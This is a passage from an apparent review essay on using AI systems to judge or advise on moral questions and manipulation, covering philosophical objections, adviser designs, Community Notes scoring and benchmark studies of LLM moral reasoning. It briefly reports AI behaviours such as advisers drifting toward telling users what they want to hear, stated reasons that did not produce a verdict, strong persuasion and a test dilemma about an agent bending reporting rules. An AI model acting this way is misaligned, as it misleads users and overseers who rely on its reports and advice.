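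Detecting manipulation is partly a matter of fact. A shopper who trusts a tool's warning that a chatbot has hidden instructions, or has made a false claim about an app, defers as harmlessly as someone who trusts a biologist about fish. But some findings of manipulation depend on a moral judgement. On the trickery account, for example, making someone feel guilty is manipulative if the guilt is out of proportion to the offence. Suppose a man asks an old friend for a third loan and reminds her that he took her in after her divorce. A tool that flags his message as manipulative relies on some view of how much gratitude she owes him. If she accepts the warning without considering what she owes him, she has deferred on a moral question, and the objection to using Google Morals applies to her too.

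### Sparrow on moral authority

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, tells a story about Adam, whose father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, Zack will probably die, and his organs could save three people. If they do everything they can, Zack will probably live another ten years in worse health. Zack is a philosopher who spent his career arguing that people should do what is best for the greatest number, though in his own life he often put his family first. Adam cannot decide, so he installs an app that very accurately reproduces the advice a panel of professional ethicists would give. He follows its advice and sleeps well that night.

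Sparrow thinks Adam was foolish to follow an app's recommendation not to keep his father alive, and compares him with two other people. Brian uses an app to work out the compound interest on a mortgage, and Charles follows a mechanic's advice about a noise in his engine. Nobody would accuse either of them of shallow thinking, and if the advice turns out to be bad, they can tell themselves that they relied on the best information they had. But if Adam comes to believe that he should have kept his father alive, he will feel remorse about his own decision, and the app's recommendation will not console him.

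Drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, Sparrow argues from this contrast that moral questions have right and wrong answers, since otherwise Adam would have nothing to agonise over. He also argues that a moral dilemma belongs to the particular person who faces it. Adam can seek advice, but he cannot hand his decision to someone else the way Brian could hand his calculation to anyone competent.

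The value of moral advice, though, depends on who gives it. Adam would be right to listen to a woman who once had to make the same decision about her own father, even if what she says would be banal in print. Her experience gives her advice weight, and so does the way she speaks, if she is plainly serious and knows that others may hold her responsible for what she says. People judge these things partly by her face and voice.

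Sparrow then argues that a machine cannot have this kind of authority. It has not lived a life that could show it understands what is at stake, and it lacks the expressive face or body that would let people tell a wise machine from a foolish one. Its advice is worth no more than a book's. It also cannot make moral decisions of its own, because we could not recognise anything in it as remorse. He accepts that a machine's choices can have better or worse consequences, but concludes that the ethical decisions remain with the people who design and use it.

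An advocate of AI evaluators will ask why a good track record could not substitute for a life history. Sparrow denies that anyone can calculate a moral adviser's reliability as they might a mechanic's. This is hard to reconcile with his view that moral questions have right answers. If the app had been right in a thousand cases like Adam's, that would surely be some evidence that it was right in his. Sparrow could reply that there are not a thousand cases like Adam's, because who Adam is and how he has lived are part of the problem he faces. That reply is plausible for a son at a bedside, but much less so for a moderator deciding whether ten thousand similar posts amount to harassment.

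### A reply to Sparrow

Gogoshin (2023), in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, retells the story to prompt the opposite reaction. In this version Adam has a long-standing AI companion, Hal, which has recorded so much of his life that it can predict most of his choices. Time is running out, and Adam is so distressed that he considers flipping a coin. Nobody else knew his father as well as he did, so he turns to Hal, which knows Adam better than anyone else does, and takes its advice about what his own values imply. He accepts that he alone is responsible for the result. Gogoshin thinks few people would criticise him.

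The reply also disputes the role Sparrow gives to remorse. Remorse may be how people come to notice what matters morally and act on it, but a machine might do both without it. Most wrongdoing comes from weakness of will, selfishness and inattention, and a machine would probably follow its own advice more easily than a person would. Gogoshin might well take a message on a tea towel seriously without knowing anything about who put it there.

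Hal's story shows that advice can be useful even when it does not come from someone with a relevant life history. But Hal is only helping Adam apply values Adam already has, and Howell finds this kind of deference much less troubling than asking what to value. The story gives Adam no reason to listen if Hal tells him his values are mistaken. Gogoshin grants that it does not make Hal an ethical expert.

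Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, observes that critics of moral machines, including Sparrow, often leave unclear how much they mean to rule out. They may deny only that a machine can be a full moral agent, or also that it can be "functionally moral", a much more limited achievement. A platform that wants software to remove abusive posts needs it only to be functionally moral.

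### Standing behind a claim

Sparrow's account of authority fits a friend's advice better than a court's judgment. People who go to court seldom know how the judge has lived, and most would be alarmed if the ruling depended on it. But a judge, like the woman who once faced Adam's decision, gives her opinion under her own name, and other people can hold her responsible for it.

In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) take from the philosopher Robert Brandom the idea that to assert something is to take responsibility for defending it with reasons. For example, a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, with no idea that this is a reason to leave, does not really mean it. Sparrow and Flenady think that a machine cannot be responsible for anything, and so cannot assert anything either. They conclude that a machine's outputs give people no reason to believe them unless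 a person accepts responsibility for them.

A smoke alarm looks like a counterexample to Sparrow and Flenady's argument, because people have a good reason to leave the building when it goes off, even if they have no idea who made it. Sparrow and Flenady could reply that the manufacturer has already accepted responsibility for the alarm. In that case their argument does not rule out AI evaluators whose outputs a company answers for, provided that the company can fairly answer for outputs it could not foresee.

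This argument applies to every kind of claim, including moral verdicts and findings of manipulation, in both private and public use. Sparrow's 2021 argument covers only moral verdicts and is strongest for private decisions like Adam's. Someone who uses a tool to find out whether a sales chatbot has hidden instructions is much more like Charles with his mechanic. The main lesson of Sparrow's argument for public use is that officials who adopt an AI evaluator remain responsible for what they do with it.

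### The threat of algocracy

Neither objection explains what would be wrong with a government that used an accurate AI evaluator, understood it reasonably well and took full responsibility for the results. Danaher's explanation, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), starts from the people subject to the decisions. He uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms organise the information used to make decisions, and so limit how people can take part in them. A tax authority whose software chooses which households to audit is already partly algocratic, even if officials sign the audit letters.

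Danaher is concerned with legitimacy, which a public decision-making process needs to exercise coercive authority rightfully. Some theorists hold that legitimacy depends only on results. Danaher objects that a process could then be legitimate even if it treated witnesses cruelly, as long as the cruelty made its verdicts more accurate. Others hold that only the procedure matters, but a procedure can treat everyone with respect and still predictably lead to terrible decisions. Danaher thinks both count. Accuracy therefore counts in an evaluator's favour, but it isn't enough to make the evaluator's decisions legitimate.

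Danaher models his argument on David Estlund's discussion of epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. Estlund argues that being better at finding the right answers does not entitle some people to rule others, because he thinks power over people must be justified in terms they can understand. Danaher argues that algorithms raise the same problem in a worse form. In his view, a procedure is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it, and growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by reducing the scope for both.

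Danaher illustrates the danger with Amazon's warehouses, where software assigns each item to whatever shelf has room, so very different products end up side by side. This system wastes less than the old method of grouping similar goods. The workers know what it is for, but they cannot find anything without it. Danaher fears that citizens could end up in the same position with respect to their own government.

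Danaher argues that respecting people as moral equals means letting them examine and challenge the factors that led to a decision, though not every technical detail. He thinks it is not enough for citizens to know a system's purpose, for example that it picks out likely tax evaders. Giving people this ability will be difficult, he argues, because companies and agencies keep their algorithms secret, programmers often cannot explain the rules their own machine-learning systems follow, and each new system interacts with many others.

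Danaher was writing about data-mining software. An LLM can write out reasons for its verdict, but they answer his complaint only if they are the reasons that produced the verdict. Timcke (2025) raises a similar worry about AI agents, which act with relatively little supervision. Timcke argues that these agents undermine legitimacy because even their developers struggle to discern the reasoning behind their actions.

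### Opaque human institutions

Human institutions can be opaque too. Juries in England and the United States normally give no reasons, and very few patients could follow the evidence behind a new drug's approval. Danaher considers the point that people already depend on experts to make and explain many decisions that affect them. He answers that this is a compromise between good results and public participation, and that society should overcome it if it can. He adds that data-mining may widen the gap between those who understand a decision and those it affects.

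That answer is reasonable as far as the ideal goes, but it is less help to someone choosing between an AI evaluator and an existing institution, because what would be lost depends on the institution. A jury gives no reasons, but it consists of ordinary citizens, so replacing it with software would remove people from one of the few places where they exercise public power directly. A drugs regulator that publishes long explanations gives the public little part in its decisions, so the main loss there would be that people understood the decisions less well. A benefits office that turns people down by form letter gives them neither a part in its decisions nor an understanding of them. Danaher's argument is already an objection to that office, and it gives claimants little reason to prefer the office to an AI evaluator.

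In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Volkov (2025) argues that opacity makes government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights and of obligations owed to the public. Algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to have such obligations. The standards that people apply to human governments therefore have less force against algorithms, and critics need new grounds for objecting to them. One possible ground is that the officials who choose to use an algorithm have obligations of their own. Citizens can demand reasons from these officials, who cannot justify a decision by saying that the software made it.

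Danaher accepts that algorithms could help an understaffed tax agency catch evaders and that, with careful design, they might be less biased than officials. He regards the loss of participation and comprehension as a real drawback that has to be weighed against these benefits. Although he is pessimistic about avoiding this loss, he does not conclude that governments should stop using algorithms.

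The argument concerns coercive public power, so it applies to verdicts about manipulation as well as verdicts about right and wrong. If a regulator fined a company under Article 5 of the AI Act because of a detector's output, it would owe the company reasons that the company could examine and contest. The argument does not apply to a shopper's browser tool, because she can ignore or uninstall it.

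Social media platforms fall somewhere in between. They are private companies, and a user who dislikes their decisions can leave. But a woman who sells her pottery through a single platform may lose more when it closes her account than she would from many government fines. The harder it is for her to leave, the stronger her claim to an explanation she can contest and a say in the rules.

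## The case for AI as adviser, with people deciding

Howell, Sparrow and Danaher object mainly to letting a machine settle moral questions. People who agree with them may still want help with the parts of moral judgement that people do badly, such as collecting facts and noticing conflicts between their own beliefs. An artificial moral adviser is an AI system that gives this help but leaves the decision to a person. Supporters disagree about how much the adviser should tell that person.

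Suppose Joan has a £3,000 bonus to give away. The hospice that looked after her father needs a new roof, and she has more or less promised its fundraiser that she will help. She also believes a stranger's life matters as much as a neighbour's, and a charity that hands out mosquito nets abroad would probably do more good with the money.

Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, reject what they call exhaustive enhancement, in which designers would build a moral theory into a machine, the machine would work out what a person should do, and the person would obey. One of their objections is that people disagree about which theory to build in. They cite MIT researchers who asked over two million people around the world how driverless cars should act in moral dilemmas and found that the answers varied significantly between cultures. Another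 objection is that a fixed theory would block moral progress, since a machine built in the nineteenth century would still give that century's advice about slavery.

They also argue that computers lack the emotional sensitivity that moral judgement requires. In their example, a man is about to boil some unfamiliar animals that look like mussels when the animals speak to him. They expect a computer to advise him to treat the animals as mussels anyway. This objection is less convincing now, because an LLM given that description would be very unlikely to ignore the talking. It might still be insensitive to the animals' interests, but the first two objections do not depend on whether it is.

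### An adviser that applies the user's own values

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) proposed the best-known design in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*. They start from the fact that people often fall short of their own standards. A shopper who cares about hens may still choose eggs by the picture on the box because she has no time to find out how each farm treats its birds. The adviser would gather the facts and rank the options by how well they fit the user's principles. Because its advice depends on those principles, it can differ from one user to another, unlike the verdicts of an ideal observer.

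Joan would answer questions about what she thinks is right in various situations. The software would work out from her answers that she counts strangers equally and takes promises fairly seriously. It would then look up what each charity does with its money, and might rank the nets first and the hospice second. If she had put more weight on promises, it might reverse the order. Giubilini and Savulescu also imagine connecting the adviser to sensors that detect when someone's physical state is likely to distort their judgement. If Joan had just come home from the hospice in tears, such a system might suggest that she wait a day.

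A user could have terrible principles, so Giubilini and Savulescu would have a panel of experts set basic limits on the adviser, such as never recommending killing or stealing. They accept that the adviser would then be no use in the rare cases where killing or stealing is right. Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, point out that deciding where to set the limits is itself a stance on right and wrong, so the limits reintroduce the disagreement about moral theories.

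Galatolo and colleagues also worry that an adviser built on the user's own principles could become an echo chamber. Giubilini and Savulescu reply that people's principles often have consequences they dislike. The adviser may tell someone who wants to do as much good as possible to give away most of his income. He might then decide to give a third of it, or conclude that he does not hold that principle after all. Philosophers call the result of adjusting principles and particular judgements to each other reflective equilibrium. But this works only when the advice surprises the user. A man who believes that charity begins at home would be told to give close to home, and would have no reason to reconsider.

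Giubilini and Savulescu reject moral relativism, and hope that later versions of the adviser would suggest other values to users instead of always deferring to theirs, and perhaps even act as a "persuader". That would be quite different from helping Joan apply her own principles, and systems of this kind already out-persuade champion debaters.

### An assistant that asks questions

Lara and Deckers propose a Socratic assistant, which helps people reason and leaves the conclusion to them. It might ask Joan why she prefers the hospice, and whether she would feel as bound by a half-promise to a charity she had no connection with. It might point out that she needs some further reason to treat her father's hospice as special if she also counts all lives equally. It would supply facts, such as how much of the roof money the hospice has already raised. Once she had decided, it could advise her on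 how to carry out the decision.

Under this design, the developers do not need to know the right answer to Joan's dilemma. Joan has to find her own reasons and can explain them to the fundraiser, so she also gets some of what Hills says is missing from a bare verdict.

The assistant is less neutral than it looks, though. *AI Moral Enhancement* notes that Lara and Deckers also want it to assess whether the user's judgement is ethically plausible, which requires some view of what is right. Its choice of questions can also act as advice. If it asked Joan five questions about her promise and none about malaria, it would imply that the promise mattered more.

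Galatolo and colleagues say that Lara and Deckers never specify what pattern of reasoning the assistant should follow, and propose one. The system lists the possible actions and their likely consequences, turns abstract values into rules for the particular situation, and then checks the consequences against those rules. For Joan, "loyalty" might become "don't let down people who are counting on you", which would matter more if the hospice had already ordered the tiles. The openly available LLMs the team tested varied considerably in how well they did this kind of reasoning.

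An adviser could also leave the choice to Joan while steering her towards one answer. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, argues that technology should strengthen people's capacity to decide for themselves rather than influence their behaviour directly. A nudge changes how a choice is presented in a way that makes one option more likely, and whether it is acceptable on this view depends on how it works. Some nudges encourage people to reflect, for example by suggesting that they sleep on a decision, while others exploit mental shortcuts. If the software learned which photographs moved Joan and showed them at the right moment, it would influence her in a way she could not easily notice, which is manipulation on Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition.

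Software that detects manipulation can also be an adviser. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes a tool that underlines loaded language, selective quotation and similar techniques, and explains each flag in a line. Readers could hide any category of flag they found unhelpful. If the hospice's appeal implied that patients would be sleeping in the rain, the tool could highlight the sentence and link to the surveyor's report, leaving Joan to decide whether the appeal was unfair. Forethought estimates that checking an hour's reading this thoroughly would cost at least $1 and perhaps hundreds, so the tool would make most sense for texts that are important or have many readers.

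### Advice as inspiration

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, favour the Socratic design because of how people learn from one another. A friend can tell you it is raining, in which case your belief depends on the friend's reliability, or can point at the window so that you can rely on your own eyes. Landes and colleagues want advisers to be "inspiration machines", which work like the friend who points, rather than "authority machines", whose users take the advice at face value.

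Whether an AI's output works as instruction or inspiration depends more on how the user treats it than on its wording. The question "Are you sure you want to give it to the hospice?" can work as an instruction, and "You should pay for the roof because you promised" can work as inspiration if Joan treats it as a claim to test.

The paper gives several reasons for preferring inspiration. People who stop practising moral judgement may get worse at it, much as drivers who rely on navigation apps are slower to learn their way around. If the adviser became unavailable, its users would be no better at deciding than before. The paper also cites the philosopher Iskra Fileva, who argues that people owe it to their community to use their own moral judgement, since otherwise they free-ride on everyone else's thinking.

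Another advantage of inspiration is that its source need not be sincere or even know what it is talking about. In one of their examples, a biologist's colleague jokes, as he always does, that she has messed up her statistics. She thinks back over her paper and finds a mistake. Sparrow and Flenady's complaint that a machine cannot stand behind its claims has little force when people use its advice this way.

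The difficulty is getting users to take such a machine seriously without obeying it. The biologist might well laugh off the joke but check her work if a colleague trained in statistics asked the same question. An adviser therefore needs a reputation for being worth listening to, but that reputation also leads people to defer. Landes and colleagues recognise the problem but leave it largely unsolved. They add that people usually expect digital assistants to make choices easier, which this one would not.

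They also judge an adviser by whether it makes its users better people. This is a sensible test for Joan's private reflections, but where the money goes matters more to the families who might receive the nets. When a decision affects other people, a design that improves the decider may not be the one that improves the decision.

### Whether people have stable values to apply

All of this assumes that people use moral advice roughly as its designers intend. Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, argue from research in psychology that people do not. Their main target is Giubilini and Savulescu's design, which needs a record of the user's values. People's values shift with experience and context, and people partly construct their preferences in response to the options in front of them. Joan might answer the adviser's questions as an impartial citizen at home and as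 a daughter at the hospice. Liu and colleagues say she could never enter her true values free of such influences. They think people need this flexibility to cope with new situations.

Giubilini has since conceded part of the point. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, which he co-wrote, says that many earlier proposals, including his own with Savulescu, disregarded how often people's values change and people fail to recognise their own values. It proposes training an LLM on a person's views and past decisions to infer their values as they change. The LLM might show Joan that she has given to local causes every year while telling her friends that distance doesn't matter. She would still have to decide whether to change her giving or her principles.

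Some of the variation is also worth correcting. If Joan gives twice as much because a leaflet happens to have a photograph, she may well wish she didn't. Liu and colleagues say that no objective standard makes one way of seeing a situation better than another, but an adviser could still help her meet her own standard.

Their second objection, which is harder to answer, is that deciding whether to accept moral advice is itself a moral judgement, open to the same biases the adviser was supposed to correct. They recall Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a young man torn between going to war and staying with his mother. If he consults a priest whose leanings he knows, he has already partly chosen the answer. They also cite studies in which people were more willing to act on an AI system's judgement when it fitted their existing moral and political views. An adviser that learned from which advice its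 users accepted could end up telling them what they wanted to hear.

Liu and colleagues think a Socratic assistant might do better, though Joan could dismiss an awkward question as easily as an awkward recommendation. They also fear that people will instead stop deliberating and simply obey. Joan's final decision would be a poor safeguard in either case, because she would either reject the advice that would have corrected her or accept everything the assistant recommended.

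They see more promise in a narrow adviser for doctors, who already share a framework of four principles: respecting autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and being just. Developers could train it on past consultations with hospital ethicists. But the record of medical advisers was not encouraging when they wrote. Giubilini and Savulescu had used IBM's Watson to illustrate what such software could do. Liu and colleagues report that Watson made unsafe recommendations for treating cancer and that IBM shelved the project in 2020.

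### Preemption and its alternative

When an adviser gives a verdict, its user has to decide how much weight to give her own reasons. Preemption, whose best-known recent defender is Linda Zagzebski, is the view that an authority's judgement should replace those reasons. On this view, a patient who accepts that her doctor is much better at diagnosis should believe the diagnosis and stop weighing her own theory about her symptoms.

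The main argument for following an AI system's advice rests on track records. Suppose a system gets 90% of yes-or-no questions in some field right, a user gets 70% right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 34 questions in every 100, and the system will be right on 27 of those. The user scores 90% if she always follows the system, but 80% if she keeps her own answer in a random half of the disagreements.

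*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) argues that the standard objections to preemption, the view that an authority's judgement should replace a person's own reasons, are stronger when the authority is an AI system. Any authority can miss something that a layperson knows, but an AI system's impressive record may lead users to assume that it has considered everything. People can become trapped in a community that trusts bad authorities, and AI systems show fewer of the signs, such as hesitation, that might make those people suspicious. Someone who drops her own reasons may also get nothing to replace them if the system gives only an answer, or gives reasons that played no part in producing it.

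Lange would have people treat the AI system's output as one reason among others, though often a weighty one. This is a total evidence view. In practice, users defer to a system that has proved itself reliable unless one of four conditions holds. Joan might apply them to an AI system that estimates how much good charities do per pound:

1. The question lies outside the area in which anyone has validated the system. It may have a good record on health charities abroad but none on hospice roofs.
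2. There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same mistake.
3. A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
4. The user knows something that the system plausibly did not consider. The fundraiser may have told Joan that a ward will close without the new roof.

The same arithmetic shows when this improves on preemption. Suppose the user correctly overrides the system in five of the seven disagreements in which she is right, and wrongly overrides it in only two of the other 27. She then scores 93%, which is higher than if she always followed the system. If the conditions don't help her tell those cases apart, she would do better to defer.

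Because deference is the default, Lange's rule and preemption recommend the same thing in most routine cases. The rule protects users only if they notice when a condition applies. Lange thought few AI systems of the time would easily qualify for this deference, and listed medical imaging tools that had gone through rigorous clinical validation among the closest.

Lange is writing about expert knowledge in general. The rule gives much weaker support for deferring to an AI system's moral verdicts, because nobody can validate a system on questions whose answers are in dispute, and on most such questions some equally thoughtful authority disagrees. Joan could reasonably defer to the system about what mosquito nets achieve while deciding for herself what she owes the hospice.

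### Community Notes

A group of people can also decide together what to do with the software's advice. On the social media platform X, users can write a note that adds context to a misleading post. The note appears with the post only if people from across the political spectrum find it helpful.

A simple majority vote would let the larger political camp publish whatever it liked. X's scoring software, whose code is public, instead estimates a viewpoint for each rater and each note from the pattern of past ratings. In simplified form, it models each rating like this:

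rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's own score + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

If one camp rates a note helpful and the other rates it unhelpful, the last term accounts for the split, and the note's own score stays low. If raters who usually disagree both find a note helpful, the last term can't account for their agreement, so the note's own score rises. X publishes a note when that score is high enough.

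If a post claimed that the mosquito-net charity spent most of its donations on salaries, an AI system could find the accounts and draft a note within minutes. Forethought reported in December 2025 that the first notes written by bots had appeared on X in the previous few months, and that they went through the same human approval as any other note. In its view, bots had already been shown to write notes that people find helpful, at least for some kinds of post. It gives no approval rates, and a note that both camps rate as helpful may still be false.

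The main attraction of AI-written notes is speed, since a note does more good before a false claim spreads than after. Forethought estimates that covering a post costs roughly 1 to 10 cents. At that price, raters' attention becomes the scarce resource.

Forethought therefore suggests training AI classifiers to predict which notes a broad consensus of readers would find helpful. Notes could then go live sooner, with readers' actual ratings as a check. This would shift the decision to publish from people to software. At present, people must approve a note that an AI system proposes before it goes live. Under the suggested rule, software would write the note and publish it if it predicted that people would approve. People could only correct it later, when many readers had already seen it. The prediction would also be least reliable on new controversies, where past ratings are a poor guide to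 who will disagree with whom.

A platform could use the prediction only to choose which drafts raters see first. That would save some time, and people would still decide what to publish.

### When advice becomes delegation

Whether AI advice differs from delegation in practice depends mostly on what happens when people do nothing. Under X's present rule, a draft note that nobody rates stays unpublished, so the decision stays with people even when they are busy. Suppose instead that a platform removed every post its AI evaluator flagged unless a moderator objected within an hour. Moderators could have full authority to object, but the evaluator would still decide any post they were too busy to review.

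The person deciding also needs enough information to judge the AI's advice. A moderator who sees only the AI's score of 0.87 for a post has no way of knowing when to disagree. If she can read the whole conversation and the rule that the post supposedly broke, she may notice that an apparent threat is a song lyric. People often accept advice without checking it, so a platform would have to test whether its moderators catch such mistakes, for example by slipping some wrong recommendations into their work and counting how many they reject.

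The person deciding must also have time to disagree with the AI. If agreeing takes one click and disagreeing requires a written justification, a moderator with 600 posts to review in a morning will learn to agree.

Joan has no quota and can take as long as she likes, so whether she makes the decision herself depends on what she does with the advice. If she gives the money to the mosquito-net charity, she will have to ring the fundraiser. She may have used the software for every fact and still be able to tell him why she thinks the nets matter more than her half-promise. If she can tell him only that the software ranked the hospice second, she has delegated the decision, even though she made the payment herself.

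## How well AI systems judge moral questions

Researchers have no ground truth, meaning an independent standard of the right answer, for moral questions such as whether someone ought to keep a half-promise. They therefore can't score an AI system's moral judgements the way engineers score a spam filter against messages already known to be spam. Instead, they measure whether the system agrees with people, whether people like its advice, or how well it reasons.

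*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested LLMs on moral questions. In 52 of them, researchers compared the model's judgements with a reference, such as a crowd's or an expert's verdict. Only 10 assessed whether a verdict was reasonable, meaning within acceptable bounds whether or not it matched anyone's answer. *Beyond Verdicts* favours assessing reasonableness, because reasonable people disagree about many moral questions and there is often no single correct answer.

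Answer keys can still be used for some moral questions. Almost everyone agrees that it is wrong to drown a dog for fun, and a model that got such cases wrong would be unfit to judge anything. But people rarely need an AI evaluator for cases like that.

### Agreement with people

Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study in which Matthew Grizzard and colleagues had two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, predict how people would rate 60 situations. The predictions correlated strongly with the average ratings of 940 people but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate bad actions as worse than people did, and good and neutral ones as better.

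A high correlation with human judgements can hide this kind of error. An evaluator could rank a platform's posts in the same order people would and still suspend users whom a human panel would only warn.

Larger models come closer to people, but slowly. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model configurations on dilemmas from the Moral Machine, the worldwide survey about driverless cars that Lara and Deckers cite. He varied nine factors, such as the ages of the people at risk, and measured how strongly each one influenced a model's choices. He then calculated the distance D between the model's pattern of preferences and the human average. If S is the model's size, meaning how many adjustable numbers it contains, the relationship is roughly:

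D ∝ S^(−0.10)

A model ten times larger is only about 21% closer to people's judgements, and halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times larger. Size explained about half of the variation between models. Models that reason at length before answering were closer to people's judgements than their size alone would predict.

Matching people's average preferences is an odd goal, though. Two of the nine factors are social status and physical fitness. If people on average would rather save a high-status pedestrian than a low-status one, a model has to match that preference to score well. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) argues by analogy that perfectly predicting people's answers to maths questions would not show that a system understood maths, because it would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that multiplication always makes a number bigger.

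### Advice that readers prefer

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' moral questions in *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* column, and researchers have compared his advice with a chatbot's more than once. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) had 900 people rate advice from Appiah and GPT-4o on 50 dilemmas. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, people rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate, while ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. In a separate study, people also preferred a GPT model's explanations of moral judgements to those of other people, though by small margins.

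Terwiesch and Meincke had already run a similar contest with GPT-4 at the Wharton business school, described in *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* (2023). The judges were people recruited online, MBA students and a panel of experts, and none were told which advice came from the AI. The online recruits preferred the AI's advice to Appiah's 59.6% of the time, according to Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?* Even experienced professionals could not tell which was more useful.

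The Wharton group's 2026 work examines what makes people trust such advice. Penn Today reports that most people would rather not take ethical advice from a computer, but that participants who were reluctant at first became more accepting as they saw how good the AI's reasoning was. This is encouraging if the reasoning is good, but the same demonstration would also make people trust a bad adviser whose reasoning only looks good.

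Presentation may strongly affect how people rate AI systems' moral answers. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, had people compare GPT-4's answers to moral questions with those of university students. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the model's apparent superiority to its style. Appiah credited the AI's persuasiveness and its ability to find a "cultural average". Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments also suggest that presentation matters, since participants felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that people should be sceptical of studies of AI's ethical ability, given how difficult the column's questions are.

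High ratings show that people are likely to trust an AI system's moral advice. They are much weaker evidence that the advice is right, because the raters had no established correct answers to check it against.

### Picking out what matters

Most written test cases already point out some of what matters morally. For example, a test might describe a man who "reads a colleague's private messages without her permission". The words "private" and "without her permission" identify the problem. In life, the colleague might have gone to fetch coffee, and her screen would be one of many things the man could see. Kilov and colleagues call the ability to notice what matters in such a scene moral sensitivity. Of the 69 papers in *Beyond Verdicts*, only one gave models raw information and left them to pick out what mattered.

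Kilov and colleagues first tested how much difference this makes by giving twelve published vignettes, or short written scenarios, to six models: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3. Each model had to identify the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion, and list any further information it would need. Twenty-two members of the public did the same for three vignettes each, and the researchers kept the best human answer to each vignette. Then 590 other people compared the answers in pairs.

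From these comparisons the researchers estimated a strength for each competitor. If one competitor's strength is *a* and another's is *b*, the chance that a judge prefers the first is:

1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

GPT-4o's strength at identifying relevant features was 0.33 higher than that of the human answers, which means judges would prefer GPT-4o's answers about 58% of the time. No model did significantly worse than people on any of the five tasks.

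The second experiment used twelve scenarios from an unpublished collection, so the models could not have seen them in training. The researchers removed morally loaded words and left the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. This time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's strength at identifying relevant features was 0.35 below that of the human answers, so judges would prefer its answers only about 41% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 also did significantly worse than people, while GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 stayed roughly level with them. None of the six differed significantly from people at giving reasons or reaching clear conclusions.

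Professional philosophers also took part in the second experiment, which used only twelve scenarios, and did no better than the public. This may be because training in moral philosophy doesn't help people with everyday dilemmas, or because the judges, who came from the general public, couldn't recognise a better answer. If the judges couldn't, their verdicts on the models are less informative too.

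The philosopher Seth Lazar, who worked on both of these papers, has since reported more favourable results. *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* describes a follow-up test with 1,000 computer-generated cases. Lazar's team had models list the morally relevant features of each case, then repeated the exercise after adding irrelevant detail, a surrounding chat transcript or another distraction. The models picked out much the same features either way, although the distractions badly confused one very small model. Lazar thinks that moral sensitivity in short texts now looks basically solved, but he acknowledges that the test may be too easy.

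A model that overlooked the same important fact both times would also score well on this measure. A model can list the right features and still let the wrong ones influence its verdict. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites a 2026 study in which incidental emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity.

Text may also be the easiest medium for models, because whoever describes a situation in a few hundred words has already mostly decided which details matter. Earlier researchers found models far worse than people at understanding social norms in first-person video. Lazar's lab has begun testing models on such video and has annotated 190 clips, but makes no definitive claims yet. Poor judgement of video would matter for a robot in a care home, but hardly matters for a platform that moderates written posts.

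### Grading the reasoning

In *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) graded moral reasoning on a much larger scale. They assembled 1,000 dilemmas averaging 195 words each. In some, a person wants advice, for example on whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend cooked to show they care. In others, an AI agent must decide for itself, for example whether to bend reporting rules so that sick children get scarce medicine.

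For each dilemma, an expert in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for good reasoning, and a second expert reviewed them. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3. In the case of the meal, noticing the friend's effort might be worth +2, while recommending a cruel reply might be worth −3. An LLM, GPT-oss-120b, marks which criteria an answer meets. The answer's verdict earns no points. To check that the criteria did not favour one side, the team had philosophers argue well for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The two sets of answers averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of a possible 1.

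The team tested 14 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and graded the notes that these models write before answering. Where a model's maker keeps the notes secret, the team generally had to grade summaries instead. On average, the models satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 48% of those about weighing considerations against one another. (The paper's text gives averages of 77.5% and 41.5%, which do not match its table.) In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro did not identify the risk that young chess players who relied too heavily on an AI tutor might think less independently and so do worse in tournaments. A model's scores in maths and coding did not predict how well it did on this test.

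It is hard to know how bad 48% is. The philosophers' careful answers, about 500 words each, were also far from perfect on these criteria, and good advice about a friend's terrible cooking might well leave out half of what an expert could think of.

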